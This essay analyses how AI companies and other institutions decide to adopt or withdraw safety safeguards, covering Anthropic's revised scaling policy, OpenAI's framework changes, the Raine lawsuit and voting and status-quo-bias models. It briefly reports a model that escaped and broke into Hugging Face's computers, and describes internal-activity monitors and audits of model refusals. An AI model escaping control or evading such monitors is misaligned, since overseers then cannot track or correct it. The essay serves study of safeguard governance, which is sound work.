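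A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed the world into acting. Karnofsky doubted that it would, because there can be a long period in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, even after a large controlled trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

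That example also matters for withdrawal, although Karnofsky did not use it that way. Given the same evidence, the classifiers would stay if a manager had to prove that the model was safe without them, but could be removed if the safety team had to prove that the model was dangerous.

Karnofsky considered leaving the old promise in place and invoking its escape clause when needed. He feared that nobody would react, and that other developers would learn that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also wanted people to judge each revision on its merits. He thought bad reasons should not be enough to change a good policy, but that a policy should not be hard to change merely because it exists.

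### The critics' replies

Many people had understood the pause as a binding promise, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. Some had relied on it when deciding whether to work there or support the company. They complain that a commitment means nothing if the company can change it whenever it becomes too hard to keep. The escape clause, a footnote about rivals, only partly answers this complaint, because it is easy to miss and Anthropic did not invoke it.

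Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. He gave the company credit for admitting this, because he thought it more honest to break a promise openly than to change the policy quietly just before a release.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this outcome in July 2024. As Gallagher recounts, they argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate the cost. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic fits that prediction, though he draws a different lesson from it.

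Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a different complaint in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She argues that the policy focused on future catastrophes from the beginning and neglected harm from current systems, and that the old promise to pause never protected the people most likely to be hurt. Criminals have already misused Claude for fraud.

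Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but became more positive. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they already doubted that Anthropic would have paused. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, for example that its board would have to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level.

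Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, nine months after dropping its implied promise to do so, which shows that a pause was still possible without the promise. However, the company chose when to pause and can choose when to resume. Under the old policy, outsiders could have compared its decision with a written condition.

### How staff treated changes to the classifiers

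Karnofsky also gave a rare account of how people at Anthropic decide whether to weaken a working safeguard. Customers ask for exemptions from the company's classifiers against weapons misuse. When Anthropic switched the classifiers on, it published a report explaining why it believed its protections met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky has since seen many decisions about granting exemptions or changing the classifiers, and he says people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update.

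He thought this discouraged, but did not forbid, changes that would raise the risk. If he is right, a duty to publish can deter the withdrawal of a safeguard, even though outsiders read about it only afterwards. He was describing his own employer and a system he helped to run, and he gave no figures on how many exemptions staff refused. But his account is direct testimony about the decision to withdraw a safeguard, while most of the public evidence is about rules.

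The pressure would also be weaker at a company that had never explained its safeguards in detail. The freight company's manager has no report to update, so nobody will ask him to justify switching off the monitor.

### OpenAI's changes in April 2025

OpenAI made a large rule change in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities that the company tracks. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer test models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people, for example to swing an election, and would instead rely on its terms of service and look for misuse after release.

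OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. An AI safety researcher outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that this seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their systems came closer to posing it.

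With this rule change, OpenAI also stopped a kind of testing that could have delayed a release. The check that replaced it can begin only once people are using the model, so it can find misuse only after the misuse has started.

OpenAI also gave nuclear and radiological weapons somewhat less priority, moving them from its tracked categories to its "research categories", where it studies a risk but does not set the same thresholds. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information, and said it would keep the safeguard of training its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons.

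OpenAI listed both moves in the framework's changelog. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, found that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, a change he said the changelog had left out. Under a footnote in the new framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz also warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete.

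The exception in the footnote is sensible, but a company that doesn't test a model may not notice that the model has become more capable. The omission also shows why a duty to list changes is weaker than it sounds, since a reader who trusted the list would have had no reason to look for the footnote.

The new version was stronger in other respects. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it clearly better than the old one, partly because it covered the risks of misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally, but judged it too vague to commit OpenAI to much. Adler was also happy overall to see the update. Vetoing the whole revision because of the footnote would also have blocked these improvements.

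### The allegation in *Raine v. OpenAI*

The most serious public allegation that a company loosened a safeguard comes from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI that August. The Future of Life Institute cites the case as evidence of current harms and notes the family's allegation that OpenAI removed safeguards over time.

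The parents made that claim in an amended complaint in October 2025. They allege that OpenAI once instructed ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, but in May 2024 told it to continue them without encouraging self-harm. They also allege that in February 2025 the company moved suicide from its list of prohibited content to a list of topics that call for care. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it argued that Adam had bypassed its protections in breach of its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

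Changing these instructions is partly a rule change and partly the withdrawal of a safeguard. OpenAI uses the written instructions to shape how its models behave, so a new sentence can alter the protection a user gets.

One can also defend the change as a safety measure. If a chatbot refuses to talk to someone in distress, that person may have nobody to talk to, and a careful reply might help. The parents argue that by staying in the conversation, the chatbot kept their son engaged and put him in danger. A reviewer deciding beforehand would have needed evidence about how vulnerable people respond to each approach, and their responses might have differed between a short conversation and one lasting months.

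### The Pentagon's demand

A customer can also press a company to lift a safeguard. Anthropic had limited the use of its model for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use, and Anthropic refused and lost the contract.

Officials had other ways to apply pressure. According to MINT Research (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies for national defence. That would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, but a week later the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The next day, 4 March, Pentagon official Emil Michael emailed Anthropic that he thought the two sides were "very close" on the wording of a contract.

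Rita Lin, the federal judge who examined the designation, compared it with this conduct. She concluded that officials had set out to make a public example of Anthropic. They had announced the punishment on social media before they began the formal findings, which made little sense to her otherwise. She addressed how the government treated a company that refused. She did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise, or whether anyone at Anthropic could have been obliged to keep them.

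The meeting with Hegseth took place on the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. Pentagon pressure can't explain the rewrite, since Karnofsky had been working towards it for much longer. But in the same week, Anthropic gave up a general promise about future models and accepted a large loss to keep two specific limits, which shows that a company's rule changes poorly predict what it will do with a particular safeguard.

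The Pentagon asked for an exemption. Anthropic in effect had a veto, because one party to a contract can't normally change the terms alone. Within the company, though, management made the decision, and Anthropic's safety policy doesn't name anyone whose consent management would have needed to accept the Pentagon's terms.

Earlier changes had weakened safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Lifting such a ban changes a rule and also opens the model to new users, so it is a clearer case of withdrawal than dropping a pledge to pause.

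Even a limit that a company keeps may be hard to enforce, because a company that can't see how a customer uses its model has to take the customer's word that the limit is being followed. After a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

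### Monitoring that OpenAI added

OpenAI added a safeguard in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. It uses classifiers to examine a model's internal activity. This requires about 20% more computing, so a training run that would have taken 30 days takes about 36 on the same chips.

The requirement to monitor reinforcement learning applies to models at or above the level of one called Sol. Constantin reports that since 7 August the monitoring has also covered all use of Astra with tools, such as software the model can operate. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold.

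OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A veto over withdrawing safeguards would have made no difference, because OpenAI had never adopted monitoring for that model.

OpenAI adopted the monitoring within weeks of the break-in. If anyone had objected to the 20%, the embarrassment of the incident was evidently enough to overcome the objections. This is little evidence of how long a proposal for the same monitoring would have taken in June, when the 20% would have seemed like a lot to give up for protection against something that had not happened.

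The test for withdrawal will come later. If the monitors raise no serious alarms for a year, some people will argue that they are unnecessary and others that they are working.

### Withdrawals that nobody publishes

All these cases became public because a company changed a published document, a customer or a family went to court, or a model broke into someone else's computers. If the freight company's manager turned off the monitor and nothing went wrong, none of these things would happen. The public cases are therefore probably a poor sample, with many rule changes at a few large developers and hardly any routine decisions by the people who run AI systems.

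Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes by testing the models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly checks what models refuse to write about. The researchers used it to audit two OpenAI models, OpenAI's moderation tool and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues, and found that it could detect unannounced changes in company policy.

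A similar system could check whether a company has weakened its classifiers against dangerous requests, although its operators would have to handle hazardous questions carefully. It couldn't detect a change to internal monitoring, because a model's answers are the same whether or not anyone is reading its logs. A company could also exempt a few customers from a safeguard without changing what the testers see.

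Nobody outside the companies knows how many safeguards exist. Five withdrawals in a year would be alarming if the companies were running 50 safeguards, but might be routine maintenance if they were running 5,000. The total would also depend on whether a classifier that covers ten kinds of weapon counts as one safeguard or ten.

It is even harder to tell whether a veto would have changed any of these outcomes. Anthropic's policy already required the board to approve changes to the text, so the board presumably approved version 3.0. A stronger veto for the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have mattered only if the trustees had disagreed with the directors, and there is no public sign that they did. OpenAI's board could have reversed the April 2025 changes but did not.

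The companies may already hold better evidence. OpenAI's framework requires staff to document and approve every change to the systems that protect its High-capability models. A researcher with access to such records could find out how many changes removed a control, who approved them and how often somebody refused approval. If one team needed a second person's consent and a similar team did not, the researcher could compare how long each team's safeguards lasted.

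## What decision models and experiments predict

Researchers cannot yet compare how long safeguards last under different approval rules inside real companies, so the best guides are mathematical models of group decisions and experiments on how people treat existing arrangements. The models suggest that a company will often lack worthwhile safeguards if everyone must agree to adopt one but any one person may withdraw it. The experiments suggest that people dislike giving up protection they already have, but most participants were students or consumers who were not competing with anyone.

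### Veto players

The standard theory of vetoes comes from political science. To compare systems of government, Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. In this theory, change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their aims move apart, and as collective players, such as political parties, become more united. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* reports that researchers have since applied the theory to many subjects, including welfare states, government spending and monetary policy.

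*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives the example of the European Union's Council of Ministers, where by convention any one government could block legislation. The Single European Act of 1987 let a large enough majority decide instead. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the member states completed the single market within five years.

Tsebelis does not judge whether stability is good in general, because that depends on whether one likes the status quo. At the freight company, any of four vetoes can block the adoption of a monitor, but none can block its removal once it is running.

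The number of vetoes can be a poor guide to how hard a safeguard is to adopt. Suppose the privacy team would like the monitor to log 10% of the agents' actions, the legal team 50% and the security team 100%. All three must agree to any change, and each prefers the level closest to its own figure. If there is no logging now, the privacy team will accept any level below 20%, since 20% is as far from its ideal as zero. The other two teams will accept any of those levels too, so the legal team's veto makes no difference. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". The company could add five more reviewers with preferences between 10% and 100% without making the monitor any harder to adopt, but one reviewer who wanted no logging at all would block it.

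Suppose the teams settle on 15%. The privacy team now wants less logging and the security team wants more, so each will veto any change the other proposes. Logging will stay at 15% until one of them changes its mind, even if the agents become far more dangerous.

People blocked by a veto may look for a route with fewer vetoes. When President François Mitterrand refused to sign government ordinances in France, the right-wing majority passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Similarly, a manager who can't get consent to switch off a monitor might grant a broad exemption or let the monitor lapse.

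### When all must approve and when any one may

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies groups whose members share an aim but make mistakes, unlike the veto players in Tsebelis's theory, who want different things. In the model, a group of *n* people accepts a project if at least *k* approve. If each person approves independently with probability *p*, the probability that the group accepts the project is the sum, for every *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*.

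Raising *k* makes the group accept fewer bad projects but reject more good ones. Suppose each of four reviewers approves a worthwhile safeguard with probability 0.8 and a poor one with probability 0.2.

| Approvals needed | Chance of adopting a worthwhile safeguard | Chance of adopting a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 41% | 0.2% |
| Three | 82% | 3% |
| Two | 97% | 18% |
| One | 99.8% | 59% |

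Requiring three approvals instead of four doubles the chance of adopting a worthwhile safeguard, and the chance of adopting a poor one stays small. Whether unanimity is still the better rule depends on β, which Sah and Stiglitz define as the expected loss from bad proposals divided by the expected gain from good ones. For these four reviewers, their formula makes unanimity the best rule only if β is at least 16. If half of all proposed safeguards are poor, a poor one would have to do at least 16 times as much harm as a worthwhile one does good. A monitor that exposed every customer's messages might do that much harm, but one that only raised false alarms probably wouldn't.

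The model also applies to withdrawal if the "project" is removing a safeguard, which is good if the safeguard is poor and bad if it is worthwhile. With the same error rates, letting any one of four managers act is the best rule only if β is at most 1/16, meaning that bad removals do very little harm compared with the benefit of good ones. A company that requires unanimity to adopt a safeguard but lets any one manager withdraw it is therefore acting as if going without a worthwhile safeguard did little harm.

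One reason to use an extreme rule anyway is that it can save reviewing time. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a proposal moves up a chain and stops at the first rejection, so later reviewers never have to read it. In a polyarchy, the first approval is enough, which suits a manager who wants to withdraw a monitor that has started blocking every shipment. However, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the model, found that using either pure form usually makes an organisation less efficient.

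The assumption of a shared aim doesn't fit the freight company's reviewers well. The privacy team may fully understand the monitor's benefits and still veto it because of what it does to staff. Tsebelis's theory describes that disagreement better, and improving the team's judgement won't remove the disagreement.

### The unilateralist's curse

People with good intentions can still withdraw too many safeguards if each of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the general problem the unilateralist's curse (*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016). In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of an action with random error, and act if the estimate is positive. If each has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

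Suppose an action's harm equals one standard deviation (roughly the typical size) of people's errors in judging it. One person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, because the most optimistic of the four determines the outcome.

A safeguard is less likely to be used if any one person can block its adoption or withdraw it later. If any of four managers may switch off a monitor, the one who values it least decides whether it stays on. An adoption veto creates the same problem "with merely the sign reversed", as Bostrom and colleagues put it, because one pessimist can block a plan that everyone else supports. If a safeguard's net benefit equals one standard deviation of the reviewers' errors in estimating it, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of four reviewers will wrongly veto it.

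The problem is milder when people can undo the action. Switching off a monitor at the freight company may be harder to undo than it seems. All four parties would have to approve the monitor again, so a mistake could last for months.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their information, vote or let one person decide. In their simulations with five people, a majority vote does nearly as well as perfect knowledge. Even letting the tallest person decide helps a good deal, because the most extreme estimate no longer wins automatically. People can also correct for the curse individually by demanding more evidence before they act alone. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation.

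*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that rational people would make such a correction anyway, an idea it credits to Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998). A manager's decision to switch off the monitor matters only if the other three leave it on. In that case they presumably think it is worth having, which should make him doubt his own view. The argument works only if he believes the others have considered the question, and in a busy week he may assume, often correctly, that they haven't.

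Experiments show that people only partly correct for the unilateralist's curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and in others, members of the public played economic games. Everyone who could impose an event shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it. Overall, people acted alone too often. They often went ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more.

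Participants sometimes held back from an action that seemed beneficial, however, because they didn't want sole blame for a bad result. This reduced excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A company might therefore get more caution from one named manager than from forty engineers who all have access to the same switch.

Requiring everyone to agree may weaken that caution. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that two decision-makers can avoid diffusing responsibility only if one of them decides alone, and that a larger group must choose one member to decide. The theorem is about decision procedures and doesn't measure how staff behave, but it identifies a drawback of requiring unanimity to withdraw a safeguard. If four managers approve removing a monitor and a theft follows, each can blame the other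 three.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that people who act alone have often done good. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret US government papers on the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. One manager might likewise be the first to see that a safeguard is hurting people. They reply that the curse can be real even if other pressures have historically made people too deferential. A company therefore has to judge which pressure is stronger among its own staff.

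### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are hypothetical. Four reviewers vote each quarter on whether to adopt a worthwhile safeguard that is not yet in place. All four must approve, and each does so with probability 0.8, so the chance of adoption in any quarter is *a* = 0.8^4 = 0.41. Once the safeguard is running, any one of four managers may withdraw it. Each wrongly does so with probability 0.05 a quarter, so the quarterly chance of withdrawal is *r* = 1 − 0.95^4 = 0.19.

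Over many years, adoptions and withdrawals must balance, because the company can't withdraw the safeguard again until it has readopted it. If *s* is the share of time that the safeguard is in place, adoptions happen at the rate *a*(1 − *s*) and withdrawals at the rate *rs*. Setting the two equal gives *s* = *a*/(*a* + *r*), or about 69%. The company goes nearly a third of the time without a safeguard it should have, even though each reviewer is right 80% of the time and each manager 95%.

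In the next table, the adoption rule stays the same and only the number of managers who must agree to a withdrawal changes. In the last column, the safeguard has become obsolete and each manager agrees to drop it with probability 0.5 each quarter.

| Managers who must agree to withdrawal | Share of time a worthwhile safeguard is in place | Average time to remove an obsolete one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 69% | 1.1 quarters |
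| Any two | 97% | 1.5 quarters |
| Any three | 99.9% | 3.2 quarters |
| All four | Nearly 100% | 16 quarters |

Requiring unanimity to remove a safeguard almost guarantees that a worthwhile one stays in place, but it also makes an obsolete one very hard to remove. If each of four managers independently has a 50% chance of agreeing to removal in a given quarter, all four agree with probability 1/16, so the company waits four years on average. If any one manager could remove the safeguard, the average wait would be about one quarter. When an obsolete safeguard wastes $50,000 a quarter, unanimity therefore costs the company about $750,000 more than letting any one manager act. With these numbers, requiring a second manager to agree provides most of the extra protection, and most of the delay is added only when the fourth must agree too.

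Equal voting rules favour whatever is already in place. Suppose two companies each require all four people to agree before adopting or withdrawing a safeguard. One company has a monitor and the other doesn't. If each person has a 50% chance of supporting a change each quarter, each company has a 77% chance of having changed nothing after a year. Most likely, one still has a monitor and the other still lacks one. A same-review rule would therefore protect only safeguards that have already passed review.

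### When people make the same mistakes

Taken literally, the example implies that a company with a unanimity rule would wrongly withdraw its safeguard about once every 40,000 years. That figure is absurd because the example assumes that managers make mistakes independently. In a real company, managers see the same false alarms, answer to the same chief executive and lose sales to the same rival.

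Suppose that once in 50 quarters, on average, a crisis persuades all four managers to drop the safeguard. The chance of a unanimous withdrawal then rises from about six in a million to about 2% a quarter, and the safeguard is in place about 95% of the time. If the managers always thought alike, the chance of withdrawal would be 5% a quarter and the safeguard would be in place 89% of the time, whether the company required one signature or four.

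*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticises the idea that people should defer to a majority, because the majority's members may share one source of opinion. In its example, 90% of a population takes its view from a single guru, while the other 10% follow many different gurus who all disagree with that one. The minority's view therefore rests on more judgements than the majority's. Similarly, four managers who have all read the same report from the operations team may add little information beyond that report. A company would probably learn more from a single reviewer who reads the incident logs and whose bonus doesn't depend on sales.

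Repeated votes aren't independent either. In the worked example, a rejected safeguard gets a fresh chance every quarter, but a lawyer who objected in March will probably have the same objection in June. If no reviewer ever changed their mind, 41% of worthwhile safeguards would pass the first vote and the rest would never pass.

### Reluctance to adopt what cannot be undone

A strict rule for withdrawal can also make people less willing to adopt a safeguard. Suppose a monitor has a 60% chance of saving a company $10,000 a month and a 40% chance of costing it $20,000 a month, and the company will know which after one month. If it must keep the monitor for a year, it can expect to lose $24,000. If it may stop after the first month, it can expect to gain $64,000. A sensible reviewer would therefore approve the monitor only if the company could withdraw it early.

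In the worked example, a unanimity rule for withdrawal might make each reviewer more cautious about adoption, lowering the probability that each approves from 0.8 to 0.6. The chance of adoption in a given quarter would then fall from 41% to 13%, and the average wait would rise from about seven months to nearly two years. A company that replaces its AI models every year could retire a model before adopting a safeguard for it.

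*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) describes how sellers use the same reluctance when they offer a full refund to persuade customers to try a product, which the customers then find hard to give up. A trial period for a monitor might work similarly. Reviewers might approve the monitor more readily if they were promised an easy way to withdraw it, and the team might then keep it out of habit. But an operations team may grow less attached to a monitor than a shopper does to a useful product, because the team may notice the monitor only when it raises a false alarm.

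The pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic, to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, suggests that AI companies feel this reluctance too.

### Experiments on the status quo

The voting models leave out people's attachment to existing arrangements. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tested for this attachment by giving questionnaires to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, most of them first-year business students. The students were not paid. Some saw a list of new options, while others saw the same list with one option described as the current arrangement.

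In one question, students chose how a highway safety commission should divide its research budget between safer cars and safer roads. When all the options were new, 18% chose to spend 70% on cars. When the commission was already spending 70% on cars, 52% chose to continue. When it was using some other division, 16% chose to switch to 70%. The groups were small, with 28 to 80 students each. Across all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if 50% of people would choose an option when both alternatives were new, about 59% would choose it when it was the status quo.

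They estimated that an option keeps only about 83% of its support when it has to displace something else. As a rough adjustment to the worked example, this would lower each reviewer's probability of approving the safeguard from 0.8 to 0.66, and the chance that all four approve from 41% to 19%. Each manager would also be slightly less likely to withdraw the safeguard. It would still be in place less often, about 55% of the time instead of 69%, because inertia weakens all four of the approvals that adoption requires. The 83% figure comes from students' answers to hypothetical questions, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

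In another task, students played airline managers who leased aircraft for two years and could switch fleets at no cost. When a forecast of bad business came in the first year, 43% chose the larger fleet, compared with 57% when it came in the second year, after a good forecast. Only 51 students took part, but the result suggests how a safeguard might survive after the reason for it has gone.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected status quo bias to be stronger outside the classroom, because people at work have often defended their past choices to colleagues and may not notice that there is a decision to make.

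Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the questions with American online workers, 311 in a first round and 316 in a second. They found the bias in three of the four, most strongly in the question about the safety budget. It did not appear consistently when people chose the colour of a new car, possibly because changing the colour costs nothing and the result is known in advance, while a new job or investment could turn out badly. Xiao and colleagues also calculated that the original groups had been too small to give precise estimates.

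If that explanation is right, the bias may protect safeguards least when they are easy to remove, which is when they most need protection. Turning off a monitor with one setting takes seconds, and the false alarms are certain to stop. Adopting one takes longer and its results are less certain, so the bias may discourage adoption more than removal.

Real choices about insurance show a similar pattern. Xiao and colleagues recount a 1993 comparison of car insurance in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Pennsylvania drivers started with a full right to sue after an accident and could pay less by giving up part of it, and 75% kept the full right. New Jersey drivers started with a limited right and could pay more for the full one, and only 20% did. Because the drivers were spending their own money, this is good evidence that people hold on to a protection they would not have bought. But they were deciding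 on their own protection, which a manager is usually not doing.

### Paying for safety and accepting risk

Several economists have compared what people will pay to reduce a risk with what they demand for accepting a larger one. In *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) studied more than 1,500 consumers' attitudes to the dangers of an insecticide and a toilet bowl cleaner. People valued avoiding an increase in risk much more than obtaining a decrease. They would also pay extra to eliminate one risk.

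If managers felt the same way, a safeguard would be easier to keep than to introduce. A security team might struggle to get $100,000 for a new monitor, yet the company might refuse to remove an existing one to save the same amount.

Viscusi and Huber (2012), in *Reference-Dependent Valuations of Risk*, traced the gap between what people demand to accept a risk and what they will pay to reduce it largely to their reactions to changes in cost. People may resist a new expense more than a new danger. An AI monitor that became more expensive could therefore lose support even if the risk it guarded against had not changed.

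In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues surveyed 4,000 American adults about lotteries, with real rewards for their answers. They confirmed that people demand more to give up a lottery ticket than they would pay to get one. They found little evidence linking this gap to its popular explanation, loss aversion, which is the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Economists can therefore predict the gap fairly well in surveys without being sure what causes it, which makes it harder to know where else it will appear.

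Workers choosing between jobs may not demand more money to accept a risk than they would give up to avoid it. *Reference-Dependence Effects in Benefit Assessment* reports that people's starting points have no significant effect on labour-market estimates of the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The title of a related paper, *Willingness to Accept Equals Willingness to Pay for Labor Market Estimates*, states the same conclusion. A manager weighing a safeguard's cost against its benefits may be more like a worker comparing job offers than a shopper answering a survey about insecticide.

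### Overlooking the option to remove something

People may also keep a safeguard because they never think of removing it. *People Systematically Overlook Subtractive Changes* (Adams et al., 2021) found that people asked to improve something tend to add to it. In one experiment, about 200 participants could earn a dollar by strengthening a Lego structure. Each brick they added cost ten cents, and the cheapest solution was to remove a brick. 41% removed one, compared with 61% when the instructions mentioned that removing bricks was free.

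This helps explain how a company could accumulate unneeded safeguards. After an incident, staff add a check, and nobody asks whether an older one has become redundant. A yearly reminder to look for redundant checks might be enough to correct this. The same experiment also shows that people's failure to think of removal protects safeguards only weakly, since a single sentence led many more people to consider removing them. A manager gets such a reminder with every monthly bill for the monitor's computing power.

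### Why managers under competition may differ

In most of these experiments, people either made a hypothetical choice or weighed a risk to themselves. A manager who removes a safeguard may keep the savings for the team while customers or strangers bear most of the risk. Someone who would never accept a more dangerous insecticide at home might accept a small chance of harm to people he won't meet, especially if the team is about to miss a deadline.

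Competition can also change what feels like a loss. In the insurance example, drivers compared each offer with the rights they already had. A manager may instead compare the company with a rival that runs its agents without a monitor and finishes the work 10% sooner. He would then see the slower speed as a loss and removing the monitor as a way to recover it. The same dislike of losses that made drivers keep their right to sue could lead him to remove the monitor.

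Incentives can affect people's beliefs about danger as well as their choices. Lewis (2026), in the research roundup *Thinking about Issues*, summarises a field experiment in which Marco Islam and Christoph Drobner randomly varied how much people stood to gain from visiting a café during the Covid-19 pandemic. Those with more to gain went more often. They also played down the risk before the visit, without any new information, apparently to justify going. A manager with a sales target might similarly come to believe that an AI system's monitor was never very useful. He could then sincerely but wrongly tell others that the monitor was safe to switch off.

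Companies do give up protections under pressure, at least on paper, as large developers did when they retreated from their pledges to pause. Individual managers may still have the attachment found in the experiments, since an organisation can act against the wishes of most of its staff. The rule for withdrawal determines how much the typical manager's attitude matters. If any one of ten managers can switch off a monitor, a single willing manager is enough to remove it, even if the other nine would never do so.

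## How older safety rules treat withdrawal

Legislators and courts outside AI have argued for decades about who may withdraw a protection and what they must show first. US law sets three different rules for car safety, nuclear emergencies and home appliances, and German law sets a fourth for employee monitoring.

| Regime | Adding a protection | Weakening or removing one |
|---|---|---|
| US car safety standards | The regulator consults the public and must be able to defend its reasons in court | The same |
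| Emergency plans at US nuclear plants | The plant may act alone; the regulator must justify most new requirements | The plant needs the regulator's approval first if the plan becomes less effective |
| US appliance efficiency standards | The Energy Department must show that the standard is feasible and economically justified | Forbidden unless Congress changes the law |
| Devices that can monitor staff in Germany | The employer needs the works council's agreement or an arbitration board's decision | The employer may act alone |

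### Revoking a car safety rule

White (1983), writing for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 official notices in the early history of the US standard for protecting people in car crashes. In them, the government imposed a requirement, amended it, rescinded it, imposed it again and rescinded it again.

The standard at first required only seat belts, which too few people wore. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), turned to "passive restraints", which work without any action by the occupant. These were airbags, which inflate in a crash, and automatic belts, which hang from the door and close around the occupant. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. The government ordered manufacturers to fit either airbags or automatic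 belts, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year.

In 1981, under a new president and with the car industry in trouble, NHTSA revoked the requirement before it took effect. The agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA no longer thought it could predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and compliance would cost about $1 billion.

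Insurance companies sued. The manufacturers argued that a court should judge the revocation as leniently as a decision not to make a rule. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Congress had provided for judicial review of orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a safety standard, without distinguishing between them. A revocation also reverses the regulator's earlier judgement. Unlike a regulator that had never made a rule, NHTSA had to explain why it no longer accepted its 1977 finding that the requirement would save lives.

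The Court applied the usual test for federal regulations, which forbids "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. A regulator must examine the relevant evidence and rationally connect the facts to its choice, and judges may not substitute their own policy. A lower court had demanded "increasingly clear and convincing reasons" from NHTSA because Congress seemed to favour passive restraints, but the Supreme Court rejected that higher standard. White accepted that removing a rule may be easier to justify than imposing one, since removal may cost less, but held that the same test applies to both.

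NHTSA failed the test for three reasons:

- It never considered requiring airbags, although its only complaint was about belts.
- It dismissed detachable belts too quickly. Belt use in Volkswagen Rabbits was 84% with automatic belts and 34% with manual ones. NHTSA could reasonably discount those figures, because the cars would not start with the automatic belt undone and their buyers were not typical. But it had ignored inertia. A driver must fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it.
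- It did not explain why it had rejected automatic belts that owners could not detach.

The point about inertia anticipates the experiments on status quo bias. A safeguard that stays on by default can be worth having even if anyone can turn it off, as long as it is easy to turn back on.

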